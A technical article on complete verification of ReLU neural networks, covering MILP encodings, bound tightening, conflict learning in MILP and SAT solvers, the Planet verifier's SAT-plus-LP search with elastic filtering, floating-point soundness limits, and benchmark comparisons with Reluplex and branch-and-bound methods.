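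One of their test networks balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They asked whether the network could push left in four kinds of situation where it should clearly push right. Gurobi proved that it could not in three of them. For the fourth, it took under a second to find a real violation, in which the cart is near the left end of the track and moving further left, the pole leans slightly to the right, and the controller still pushes left.

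The other networks include controllers for three more classic control problems (mountain car, pendulum and acrobot), a classifier of Reuters news articles, and a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

| Network | Layer sizes | Binary variables | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | up to 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | 0.02–0.06 |
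| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | 0.02–0.65 |
| Acrobot | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–192 | 0.48–47.28 |
| Reuters | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40.30 |
| MNIST | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.54 |

The number of binary variables is a poor predictor of solving time. The two hardest acrobot queries had 173 and 192 binary variables, and the one with 192 took 14 times as long.

Lomuscio and Maganti point out that they handled a network with more than 500 ReLUs, whereas Katz and colleagues had reported Gurobi results for networks with only 300. But the larger network, the Reuters classifier, has a single hidden layer. For this network and the MNIST one, they chose outputs they already knew were reachable. They also fixed all but 50 of the Reuters inputs and left out the convolutional part of the MNIST network. These two results therefore give little idea of how long it takes to prove a query unreachable.

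### Faster search through tighter bounds

Tjeng and colleagues used the same four inequalities, but with separate values of l and u for each neuron, and focused mainly on tightening them. The best bounds come from solving two LPs per neuron, which maximise and minimise a over the relaxation of the earlier layers. This is slow, so their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and solves LPs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. For the other neurons, a more precise bound would change nothing.

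Tjeng and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributes on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Nearly all of that time went into computing bounds, while the search took 0.08 seconds and visited about two nodes. They then replaced each neuron's lower and upper bounds, l and u, with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u. With this change, the search visited 1,279 nodes on average and took 133 seconds. Computing the bounds took more than an hour per image, presumably because loose relaxations of the early layers left many more neurons for the LPs to examine. Using a single M for the whole network would make the bounds even looser.

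How many neurons remain undecided matters much more than how many there are in total:

| Network (MNIST) | ReLUs | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for provable robustness by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

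The smallest network took the longest. The bounds left more than half of its neurons undecided and could not rule out any wrong classes in advance, whereas for the largest network they ruled out almost seven on average.

For the small convolutional network trained for provable robustness, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image could be misclassified under a permitted change. They found that 4.38% could be, including those misclassified without any change. A strong attack program had found such inputs for 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof had put the figure at no more than 5.82%. They also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. However, that network misclassifies 73% of the images without any change, and those need no search.

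Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found the smallest change that causes a particular error 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from another publication, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Neither verifier keeps learned clauses about phases from a SAT solver, so the speed-up shows how much a verifier can gain from better bounds alone.

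### What MILP solvers learn from failed cases

Most major MILP solvers now analyse infeasible subproblems in some way, much as SAT solvers derive new constraints from conflicts. In 2007, *Conflict analysis in mixed integer programming* reported that MILP solvers commonly discarded these subproblems along with the information in them, and it adapted the SAT method to use that information.

Mixed-integer solvers also shrink the search in other ways. Before the search starts, presolve simplifies the program, for example by tightening bounds and removing variables whose values are already determined. At each node, the solver derives further bounds from the constraints, much as unit propagation derives literals. It can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that every valid whole-number solution satisfies but the current LP solution violates.

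In the running example, a single cut settles the query without branching. Since x1 is at most 1, a2 = x1 + x2 − 1 is at most x2, so h2 is at most max(0, x2). For x2 between −2 and 2, this gives the cut h2 ≤ (x2 + 2)/2. The first LP solution violates it, because h2 = 1 at x2 = −1, where the cut allows at most 0.5. Adding the cut lowers the maximum of y from 0 to −0.5. The triangle does not include this cut because it uses only the range of a2, not the separate ranges of x1 and x2. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an encoding of a single ReLU that is "ideal", meaning that no further cut on that neuron alone can improve it. The encoding still uses just one binary variable. But encoding each neuron ideally does not give an ideal encoding of the whole network, so the solver may still have to branch.

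*Computational Aspects of Infeasibility Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Witzig, Berthold and Heinz, 2019) compares two ways MILP solvers can learn from an infeasible subproblem. Conflict graph analysis traces the infeasibility back through the chain of decisions and derived bounds, as a SAT solver does, and produces a constraint that forbids a combination of bounds. Dual proof analysis uses multipliers from the LP solver that combine the infeasible LP's constraints into a contradiction.

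Suppose the solver in the running example tries d2 = 1 first, without the cut. It finds that h1 ≥ a1, h2 ≤ a2 + 4·(1 − d2) and y ≥ −0.25 conflict with the input limits. Adding these three inequalities gives

```
1.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 4*(1 - d2) >= 2.75
```

If d2 = 1, the left side is at most 2.5, so d2 must be 0. The conflict clause "h2 inactive" would force the same value. The inequality holds throughout the search tree because it follows from constraints that hold everywhere. In a larger network, such a constraint can include inputs and neuron values as well as phases, so it can also tighten the bounds on those inputs and values, which a clause about phases cannot do directly.

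*Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Witzig, Berthold and Heinz, 2016) reports that the open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver Xpress used conflict graphs, while Gurobi used dual proofs. By 2019, Witzig and colleagues had combined both methods in SCIP and Xpress. Applying both to infeasible LPs and to LPs that could not beat the best known solution reduced SCIP's mean solving time by 10% on MIPLIB 2017, a collection of general MILP problems. On the infeasible problems in the collection, conflict graph analysis reduced it by about 65%, while dual proofs alone made no difference. The 65% figure is more relevant to verification, because a reachability query is an infeasible program when its target is unreachable. However, the figure comes from only eight problems, each run three times, and the collection does not target neural networks.

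Learning still helps MILP solvers less than SAT solvers. In *Improving Conflict Analysis in MIP Solvers by Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning*, Mexi, Berthold and colleagues (2023) attribute this to search order. A SAT solver goes deep into one branch, and after a conflict it continues nearby, where the new clause is likely to apply. A MILP solver tends to pick the most promising open node, which may be in a distant part of the tree. It also solves an LP at most of the nodes it visits, so it visits fewer nodes in the same time.

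Conflict graph analysis also loses information because it first reduces linear constraints to clauses. *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Mexi, Berthold and colleagues, 2024) combines the linear constraints directly instead. The method is guaranteed to work when the solver branches only on binary variables and all other variables are continuous, as in the ReLU encoding. It made SCIP 5% faster on MIPLIB 2017 overall and 15% faster on problems that took at least 1,000 seconds. SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, includes it.

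Most MILP solvers also cannot produce a certificate that an independent program could check, and they calculate in floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). SCIP 10.0 introduced an exact mode that can write such a certificate for its branch-and-bound search. This mode is about ten times slower than the normal mode and solved 161 MIPLIB instances within two hours per run, compared with 342 in the normal mode.

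### MILP inside the verifiers of 2026

Several verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026 still called a MILP solver, usually for part of the work, according to the tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, used a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with tight neuron bounds from its own bound propagation. This is the approach of Tjeng and colleagues with a faster source of bounds. Vibecheck, which came second, combined MILP solving with bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a GPU. Bright, a verifier still under development, can pass individual cases from its branch-and-bound search to a MILP solver. NeuralSAT used Gurobi only for LPs and chose phases through its clause-learning search.

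## Planet: a SAT solver that chooses phases and an LP that checks them

Planet starts from the same triangle relaxation as a MILP solver with well-chosen bounds, but leaves the branching to a SAT solver. Ehlers built it by modifying the main loop of MiniSat, a small open-source SAT solver, to call the open-source LP solver GLPK during the search. MiniSat picks phases, learns clauses and backjumps, while GLPK checks whether the phases picked so far fit the network, the input limits and the output condition.

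### Setting up the Boolean and the linear half

Planet creates one Boolean variable for each phase of each neuron. A ReLU has two phases, "inactive" and "active", and clauses make MiniSat choose between them. At the start, the only other information the clauses contain about the network is the phases that the bounds already imply.

The linear half is a single LP for the whole network. It contains the input limits, the output condition, the equation for every neuron, and a triangle for every ReLU whose phase is undecided. Choosing a neuron's phase takes only one more inequality, because the triangle already includes h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. Adding h ≤ 0 makes the neuron inactive, since h is then zero and a cannot be positive, while adding h ≤ a makes it active. The solver undoes a decision by removing the inequality.

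Planet also handles MaxPool neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. The phase of a MaxPool neuron is the choice of which input is largest, so it has one Boolean variable per input. If the inputs c1 to ck have lower bounds l1 to lk, the relaxation requires the output d to be at least as large as every input, and adds one more inequality:

```
c1 + ... + ck >= d + (l1 + ... + lk) - max(l1, ..., lk)
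```

This holds because one input equals d and each of the others is at least as large as its lower bound.

### Tightening bounds with the output condition included

Planet gets its first bounds from interval arithmetic, then solves two LPs per neuron to minimise and maximise the neuron's value over the whole relaxation. Each improved bound shrinks a triangle, which can let the LPs find tighter bounds for other neurons, so Planet goes through the network repeatedly. It stops when the total change in the bounds falls below 1.0, or after 5,000 updates if it has updated every neuron at least three times.

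Tjeng and colleagues also tighten bounds with LPs, but their relaxation covers only the earlier layers. Ehlers adds the later layers and the output condition. The resulting bounds hold only for allowed inputs that meet the output condition. Those are the only inputs the solver is looking for, so the bounds cannot make it miss a solution.

In the running example, this step alone answers the query. The query asks whether y = −h1 + h2 − 1 can be at least −0.25, which means that h2 must be at least h1 + 0.75. The triangle for the second neuron requires h2 ≤ (a2 + 4)/3. The two LPs for a2 then give these bounds:

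- **Lower bound.** Since h1 is at least zero, h2 must be at least 0.75. The triangle allows this only if a2 is at least −1.75.
- **Upper bound.** Since h1 is at least a1, (a2 + 4)/3 must be at least a1 + 0.75. Writing a1 and a2 in terms of the inputs turns this into x2 ≤ 5·x1 − 4.5. With x1 at most 1, x2 is at most 0.5, and so is a2 = x1 + x2 − 1.

The range of a2 shrinks from [−4, 2] to [−1.75, 0.5], so h2 is at most 0.5. The query requires h2 to be at least 0.75, so the next LP is infeasible, and Planet can return "unreachable" before MiniSat makes any decisions.

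The new upper bound does not hold for all allowed inputs. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, a2 is 2, but y is −0.5, so this input cannot be a witness. Without the output condition, the LPs would not have improved any bounds in this example, because interval arithmetic is already exact in the first hidden layer.

Tightening bounds by LP is slow. In their survey, Liu and colleagues timed their own implementation of Planet's method on an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. It took 30 seconds, compared with about 0.0001 seconds for interval arithmetic, but gave the tightest bounds of all the methods they compared. The next tightest came from two bound propagation methods that took between one and nine milliseconds. Starting the LPs from the bounds of one of these reduced the 30 seconds to 22 without visibly changing the result. The survey tested only two networks and used code written for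 readability rather than speed, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, a solver can run a step this slow once per query, but hardly before every decision.

### The search loop

If tightening does not settle the query, the search begins. Slightly condensed, the algorithm is:

```
build the relaxation from interval bounds
tighten all bounds by LP
    (if an LP is infeasible, answer "unreachable")

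repeat:
    apply unit propagation
    push bounds forwards and backwards to find implied phases
    solve the LP for the current phase pattern
    if any of these steps fails:
        if no decision contributed, answer "unreachable"
        learn a clause and backjump
    else if every neuron has a phase:
        answer "reachable"
    else:
        decide the phase of another neuron
```

Planet checks the LP before each new decision, when the pattern is usually still partial. The triangles still constrain the undecided neurons, so the LP can become infeasible early. If this happens after ten decisions in a network with 300 ReLUs, the solver has ruled out every full pattern that contains those ten phases.

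A feasible LP does not prove reachability while some neurons are restricted only by their triangle relaxations. Planet therefore returns "reachable" only when every neuron has a phase and the LP has a solution.

MiniSat chooses which phase to guess next. SAT solvers of its kind usually prioritize variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, object that this rule ignores what is known about the network. A neuron may have a large effect on the output without having appeared in any conflict. They also argue that Planet does not make full use of how a decision changes the bounds of other neurons. Tighter bounds during the search would shrink the triangles, but computing them by LP would require repeating the slow step above many times.

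To see the loop at work on the running example, suppose that Planet skips the LP tightening and uses only the relaxation, decisions and learned clauses:

1. The first LP is feasible, because the relaxation allows y = 0.
2. MiniSat decides "h2 inactive" at level 1. With h2 = 0, y is −h1 − 1, which is at most −1. The LP fails.
3. The only decision so far must be responsible, so Planet learns the unit clause "h2 active" and returns to level 0, where unit propagation applies the clause.
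4. With h2 = a2, y is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The LP fails at level 0, so the query is unreachable.

This takes three LPs, the same number as the MILP search. Both solvers branch once, on the same neuron, so the search is too short for a learned clause to eliminate any LPs.

### Implied phases

After unit propagation, Planet propagates bounds forward and backward through the network, without solving an LP, to look for phases that follow from the ones already fixed.

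If the second neuron of the example is active, then a2 ≥ 0, so x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Pushing this backwards to the inputs gives x2 ≥ 0, because x1 is at most 1. Pushing the new bound forwards gives a1 ≥ −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5, so the first neuron must be active too. In step 4 above, Planet would therefore have had a full phase pattern before it called GLPK.

The solver can infer even more by starting from the output condition, which implies that h2 is at least 0.75. The second neuron must therefore be active, so the solver does not need to guess its phase. The run above omits this step to show a decision and a learned clause.

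Solving LPs could find the same implied phases as bound propagation, and sometimes more, because an LP includes all the constraints at once. But it would take up to two LPs for every undecided neuron after every decision. Bound propagation takes only a few additions and multiplications per weight, but it misses some implied phases, which the solver then has to guess or leave until an LP is infeasible.

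CDCL needs a reason for every phase that the solver did not guess, because conflict analysis works backwards through those reasons. The reason for an implied phase is a clause that links it to the phases it follows from. In the example, the reason for "h1 active" is the clause "h2 inactive or h1 active". This clause depends only on the input limits, so it is valid throughout the search. A reason that lists more phases than necessary is also valid, but the solver derives longer and weaker clauses from it.

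### Getting more out of a feasible LP

Checking whether an LP has a solution doesn't require an objective, so Planet uses the objective to minimise the outputs of the undecided ReLUs. This pushes each output h towards the two lower sides of its triangle, which are the ReLU function itself.

If an LP solution puts an undecided neuron exactly on the ReLU function, that solution remains valid after the solver fixes the neuron in the matching phase. One LP can therefore show that a much larger phase pattern than the one the solver had fixed is feasible. Planet caches this pattern and can skip the LP if the search later reaches the pattern or any part of it, because leaving out phases only removes constraints.

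If the minimum is above zero, Planet can also add a new clause to MiniSat requiring at least one undecided neuron to be active, given the phases fixed so far. This holds because these neurons' outputs could sum to zero if all of them could be inactive together.

In the running example with interval bounds, the first LP minimises h1 + h2. The smallest possible sum is 0.75, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.75. From this one solution, Planet learns two facts:

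- The pattern "h1 inactive" passes the LP check, because the solution has h1 = 0 and a1 ≤ 0.
- At least one neuron must be active, which gives the clause "h1 active or h2 active".

If MiniSat later decides "h1 inactive", the clause immediately makes h2 active. No allowed input fits that pattern, so the decision fails at once.

The extra clause is weaker than it could be, since h2 has to be active whatever h1's phase is. In a large network, such a clause may start with hundreds of literals, and unit propagation can't use it until all but one are false. It is more useful deep in the search, because when only one neuron is undecided, the clause fixes that neuron's phase directly.

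### Elastic filtering

When an LP has no solution, Planet uses elastic filtering to find which decisions caused the failure. Operations researchers developed this method around 1990 to diagnose infeasible linear models. It allows constraints to be violated and identifies which ones must be violated for a solution to exist.

Planet makes only the phase constraints elastic. The network equations, the triangles, the input limits and the output condition stay fixed. Each phase gets a slack variable s ≥ 0 that measures how far the solution violates it:

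```
active:     h <= a + s
inactive:   h <= s
```

The filter then works as follows:

1. Minimise the sum of all the slack variables.
2. Find the phase with the largest slack, set that slack to zero permanently, and add the phase to a list.
3. Solve the LP again. If it is still feasible, go back to step 2. If it is infeasible, stop.

The phases on the list cannot occur together, so the conflict clause says that at least one of them must be different.

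Suppose MiniSat starts the running example with a less useful decision, "h1 active". The LP is feasible, for instance with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and h2 = 1. At level 2, MiniSat decides "h2 inactive", and the LP becomes infeasible. The filter minimises s1 + s2. The query still requires h2 ≥ h1 + 0.75, so s2 must be at least 0.75, while s1 can be zero. The filter then sets s2 to zero, which makes its LP infeasible with only "h2 inactive" on the list. Planet learns "h2 active" and jumps back to level 0, undoing the irrelevant decision about h1.

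*Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes a slightly different version that enforces every constraint that stretches in a round, whereas Planet enforces only the one that stretches most. Chinneck's version needs no more rounds than the size of the smallest infeasible subset, because at least one member of every infeasible subset must stretch in each round. Planet's version lacks this guarantee and may need more LPs, but it adds only one phase at a time, so it has fewer chances to include irrelevant phases.

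Neither version guarantees the shortest list. A phase that stretched most in an early round can turn out to be unnecessary once the filter has enforced others. Chinneck recommends then running a deletion filter, which removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if the rest become feasible. The result is an irreducible infeasible subset, in which every constraint is needed for infeasibility. This requires solving one more LP per constraint.

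Reading the conflict off the failed LP, as Reluplex does with a row of its simplex tableau, would take less computation. Chinneck describes a similar shortcut, the sensitivity filter, which keeps only the constraints that affected the failed LP's objective. It removes many constraints very quickly but tends to leave larger infeasible subsets than the elastic filter, which is good at finding small ones. Planet in effect solves extra LPs to get shorter clauses.

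Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the solver makes it. Chinneck notes that isolating an infeasible subset usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to discover that an LP is infeasible, because each test LP is similar to the one before. But someone debugging a linear model isolates a subset once, while a verifier may do it after thousands of failed checks. Liu, Yang and colleagues adopted Planet's filter and found that it often took significant time. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) likewise object to earlier methods that repeatedly call an LP solver to find short clauses.

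*DeepCDCL* moves the filter to separate threads. The search continues with a clause that negates the whole list of decisions, and adds a shorter clause if a filter thread finds one. The filter threads work only on the most recent failures. They first enforce all the phases at once to confirm that the LP is infeasible, then narrow the list by binary search.

### When a learned clause prunes the search

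Learning a clause does not always save work. If the LP fails after the solver has made decisions d1 to dk, the simplest conflict clause forbids exactly that combination. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) forms its clauses this way, by negating the whole trail of decisions.

Within a single depth-first search, such a clause rules out only the case the solver has just ruled out. The solver goes back to level k − 1 and reverses dk, as plain DPLL would without the clause. It never returns to the same combination, so the clause has no further effect.

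A shorter clause can apply in parts of the search that the solver has not yet visited. In the example above, the unshortened clause would have been "h1 inactive or h2 active", which forces h2 to be active only when h1 is. When the solver later tries "h1 inactive", that clause is already true, so the solver may have to refute "h2 inactive" a second time. The shortened clause, "h2 active", forces h2 to be active in both phases of h1.

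With a single irrelevant decision, the filter isn't worthwhile, because it requires two LPs and avoids about one. The benefit grows quickly with the number of irrelevant decisions. If ten of them precede the decision that causes the failure, a solver without short clauses may have to repeat the same refutation under each of their 1,024 combinations, although triangles and implied phases will usually eliminate some combinations. The short clause prevents all the repetitions.

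A clause that lists every decision can become useful after a restart, when the solver may make the same decisions in a different order, mixed with others. Once the solver has again chosen all but one of the phases in the clause, unit propagation excludes the last one without solving an LP. The same applies when several threads search different parts of the tree and share their clauses, as in *DeepCDCL*.

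The solver can also reuse clauses in a later query on the same network with narrower input limits, because every combination of phases that was impossible before is still impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* takes this approach.

How much shortening matters also depends on when the solver checks the LP. For their survey, Liu and colleagues wrote a simpler version of Planet that leaves the SAT solver unmodified. The SAT solver proposes a full phase pattern, the elastic filter checks it, and the SAT solver uses the resulting clause to propose another. Without the filter, each clause would exclude only one pattern, and the solver would have to try every pattern to prove a query unreachable. In Planet itself, the clause from a failed partial pattern excludes many full patterns even without shortening, so the filter matters less.

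*DeepCDCL* provides a concrete example of short clauses at work. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared it with Marabou, the verifier it builds on, on a robustness query for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Three clauses about neurons a, b and c did most of the work:

1. The first clause rules out "a active".
2. The second rules out "a inactive" together with "b active". Since a must be inactive, b must be inactive as well.
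3. With b inactive, the constraints show that c cannot be active either.
4. The third clause rules out "a inactive" together with "c inactive". No possibility is left, so the query is unreachable.

*DeepCDCL* explored 17 states, 5 of them dead ends, while Marabou explored 179, 90 of them dead ends. The developers chose this single query as an illustration, and *DeepCDCL* also differs from Marabou in other ways, such as splitting the input region a limited number of times, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clauses. The derivation does show how clauses of one or two literals can combine to end a search.

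In the full test, *DeepCDCL* solved 47 more unreachable queries than Marabou, but on the MNIST networks it solved six fewer reachable ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues explain that their solver can get stuck in a part of the tree with no witness, because it stays there until it has proved that part empty. Marabou's threads cover more of the tree and are more likely to find a witness. Clause learning helps most when the solver has to rule out every case, and much less when finding one witness would end the search.

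In Ehlers's description of Planet, the phases are Boolean variables from the beginning, and every failed LP leads to a clause that MiniSat keeps. Duong and colleagues, however, group Planet with Reluplex as solvers that gave up clause learning to split on demand, which fits the published Reluplex but not Planet as Ehlers describes it.

### What Planet proves, and what rounding leaves open

In exact arithmetic, Planet is sound and complete. An "unreachable" answer is correct because no step removes a witness, that is, an allowed input that meets the output condition:

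- The triangles contain every true pair of a and h.
- The tightened bounds hold for every witness.
- An implied phase follows from constraints that every witness with the current phases satisfies.
- A conflict clause excludes only phases that the LP has shown to be incompatible with the query.

If the solver reaches a contradiction at level 0, no witness exists. A "reachable" answer is correct because the solution of an LP with a full phase pattern is a real run of the network. The search always ends because there are finitely many phase patterns, the CDCL procedure cannot repeat itself indefinitely, and each LP takes finite time. The cache does not affect this argument, since it skips only LPs that are certain to be feasible.

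Planet's implementation uses double-precision arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, rather than exact arithmetic. Its only protection against rounding errors is a fixed margin of 0.0001 when it compares values. Ehlers considered this enough for his experiments because the weights of trained networks tend not to be extreme. Planet's answers also agreed with those of the SMT solver Yices on the small networks that Yices could handle.

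But a fixed margin does not bound the error. Rounding errors depend on the size of the weights, the number of layers and the conditioning of the LP, and in an unusual network they can exceed 0.0001. The margin also limits how finely the solver can distinguish queries. In the running example, the largest possible y is exactly −0.5, so y ≥ −0.5 is reachable and y ≥ −0.49999 is not. A solver with a margin of 0.0001 may answer one of these queries incorrectly.

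The main risk is a wrong "unreachable" answer, which comes with no input to test. Such an answer depends on every LP that GLPK reported as infeasible during the run. If even one of those reports was wrong, Planet may have learned a clause that excludes the real witness, and it keeps that clause for the rest of the run. The risk grows with the length of the search. Isac and colleagues address the problem by having their solver write a proof that a separate program can check.

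Even exact arithmetic inside the solver would not account for rounding in the deployed network. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that floating-point formats cannot represent decimals such as 0.1 exactly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier offers no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively, and Planet does neither.

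Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this gap can be exploited. They built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations on the machine they run on and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, but an "unreachable" answer from Planet, or from any other solver that reasons only about real numbers, cannot rule one out in a network from an untrusted source.

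## Planet measured against SMT, integer programming and branch-and-bound

Planet's speed could come from its linear relaxation, its SAT search, or both. Ehlers's 2017 experiments partly answer this, because they include two other solvers run with and without the relaxation.

### Collision prediction

The first test network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the speed and starting direction of one of them, and how sharply each turns. It has 40 linear neurons, a MaxPool layer, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. For each of 100 examples, Ehlers looked for the largest ε by which every input can vary without changing the prediction. A bisection search between 0 and 0.05 took five queries per example, or 500 in total, many of them close to the boundary between reachable and unreachable.

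Planet competed with the SMT solver Yices and with Gurobi on a laptop, with one thread and a limit of one hour per query. Yices and Gurobi ran once on a plain encoding and once with Planet's relaxation added, and their times include computing it. From slowest to fastest, the order was:

1. Gurobi, plain encoding
2. Yices, plain encoding
3. Yices with the relaxation
4. Planet
5. Gurobi with the relaxation

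Ehlers judged both plain versions too slow for practical use. With the relaxation, Gurobi was a little faster than Planet on most queries.

Yices is a DPLL(T) solver, so it learns clauses with or without the relaxation, but clause learning alone was not enough. Gurobi has no SAT solver, although it does some conflict analysis, and it kept up with Planet when given the relaxation. Most of the gain over earlier methods on these queries therefore came from the relaxation.

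Before adding the triangle constraints, Ehlers also used LP to tighten their bounds, with the output condition included. This tightening can settle a query before any search begins. The published times do not show how many of the 500 queries ended this way.

The SAT search's contribution is harder to determine. Planet used GLPK, a much slower LP solver than Gurobi's, and spent most of its time solving LPs. It still came close to Gurobi, so its search may have made up for the slower LPs, but nobody ran Planet's search with Gurobi's LP solver. Planet's lead over Yices is just as ambiguous, because Yices calculates with exact fractions, which is much slower. Yices also explains conflicts by a method that takes less computation than elastic filtering. Ehlers suspects that this method works poorly when the LP contains many constraints that do not depend on any phase, as the relaxation does. Planet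 was also not tested with clause learning switched off, which would have isolated the effect of learning.

### Digit recognition

The second network classifies MNIST digits with an accuracy of 95%. It has 1,341 nodes, but only 18 of them are ReLUs. Most of the phase choices come from 48 MaxPool neurons with 16 inputs each, so there are 16^48 · 2^18 = 2^210 full phase patterns. (Ehlers gives 2^162, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

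In some queries, the solver searches for an image that the network classifies as a 2 with very high confidence, meaning that the output for 2 exceeds every other output by some margin. In the others, it starts from an image of a 3 and checks whether noise can make the output for 4 the largest. Pixels near the edge of the image stay fixed.

| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| "2" ahead by 20 | reachable | 4 min 25 s |
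| "2" ahead by 30 | reachable | 32 min 35 s |
| "2" ahead by 35 | none | stopped after 4 h |
| "2" ahead by 50 | unreachable | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel changed by up to 8% | unreachable | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel changed by up to 12% | none | stopped after 4 h |
| 3 read as 4, noise differs by at most 5% between adjacent pixels | unreachable | 9 min 2 s |

The margin queries are easy at 20 and 50 but hard at 35. At 50 the relaxation can rule out most patterns early, and at 20 there are probably many witnesses to find. Neither helps at 35, and Gurobi with the relaxation added also failed to solve that query within four hours, so the difficulty is not specific to Planet.

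The last query limits how abruptly the noise can vary, to imitate stains on scanned paper. It lets many pixels change by far more than 12%, yet Planet solved it in nine minutes. A query can therefore allow large changes and still be tractable if linear constraints link the inputs.

During the noise tests, Planet learned long conflict clauses, which Ehlers took as a sign that the problem was difficult. Elastic filtering cannot shorten a clause if the LP becomes infeasible only after dozens of phases are fixed, so learning helps least on these difficult queries.

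### Planet and Reluplex as branch-and-bound

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) compared Planet with Reluplex, integer programming and new methods of their own. They described all of these as forms of branch-and-bound, which makes it easier to see where the solvers differ.

Their version first turns the query into a minimisation problem. In the running example, y ≥ −0.25 holds exactly when f = h1 − h2 + 0.75 is zero or less. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25 on f, so the solver has to split. Splitting on h2 settles the query, as it did in the MILP search. A solver of this kind needs rules for picking the next case and splitting it, and a method for bounding f. It can also evaluate the network at chosen points and stop as soon as one gives a negative f.

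Reluplex and Planet both split on phases, but Reluplex has the looser relaxation. In Bunel and colleagues' formulation, Reluplex replaces the sloping upper side of the triangle with the flat limit h ≤ u. In the running example, this lowers the first bound on f from −0.25 to −1.25, no better than interval arithmetic. In their framework, clause learning is only an additional way to discard cases, and none of the new methods uses it.

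The new methods all bound f with Ehlers's triangles, but they recompute the bounds of every neuron by LP after each split, whereas Planet keeps the triangles it built at the start. They differ in how they split:

- **reluBaB** splits on the phase of the first undecided ReLU.
- **BaB** halves the range of the input with the widest range.
- **BaBSB** tries each input in turn with a fast, rough bound and halves the one that promises the most improvement.

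### Results on common benchmarks

Each solver had two hours per query, 20 GB of memory and one processor core. A "reachable" answer counted only if the accompanying input was a real witness. The benchmarks were Ehlers's 500 collision queries, 188 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, and 27 on a new set of small digit networks called PCAMNIST.

Most solvers finished all the collision queries in about ten seconds each, with Planet, Reluplex and integer programming among the fastest. The exceptions were reluBaB, which was much slower, and a direct encoding in Gurobi, which returned false witnesses. A published NeurIPS review of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018) gave the share of false witnesses as about 12% and called an error rate above 10% unheard of for such a solver.

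Bunel and colleagues attribute these errors to how the query is posed. If Gurobi only has to find a feasible point, it stops at the first one where f is zero, and the large constants in a big-M encoding may make that point slightly wrong. When they instead minimised f and stopped at a negative value, the integer program with LP-tightened bounds solved every collision query correctly. Small errors matter more here because bisection places many of these queries near the boundary.

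On the ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex did best among the existing solvers, answering 149 of 188 (79.26%) within two hours. BaBSB answered 185 (98.40%) within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. Reluplex had a higher success rate in its original experiments, but many of those runs took longer than two hours.

Planet did not solve a single reachable ACAS Xu query. Bunel and colleagues point out that it answers "reachable" only after assigning a phase to every neuron, and that it never tests specific inputs before then. The branch-and-bound methods were very fast on these queries because they sample random inputs in each branch and can stop at the first witness. A solver like Planet could run the same check at each step, so this weakness has little to do with SAT solving.

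No method solved more than half of the PCAMNIST queries. Every method slowed down as networks gained inputs or neurons, and as the true minimum of f came closer to zero. The last trend matches what Ehlers saw with the confident 2s.

### Which ingredients mattered

On 20 of the ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues measured how long each solver spent per case, or node of its search tree.

| Solver | Mean time per node |
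|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s |
| Integer program with LP-tightened bounds | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| BaB | 2.11 s |

At these rates, Planet could visit about 4.8 million nodes in two hours and reluBaB about 4,300. reluBaB spent about a thousand times longer on each node but solved significantly more ACAS Xu queries. Both solvers split on phases and use the same type of relaxation, so Bunel and colleagues attribute the difference to the recomputed bounds.

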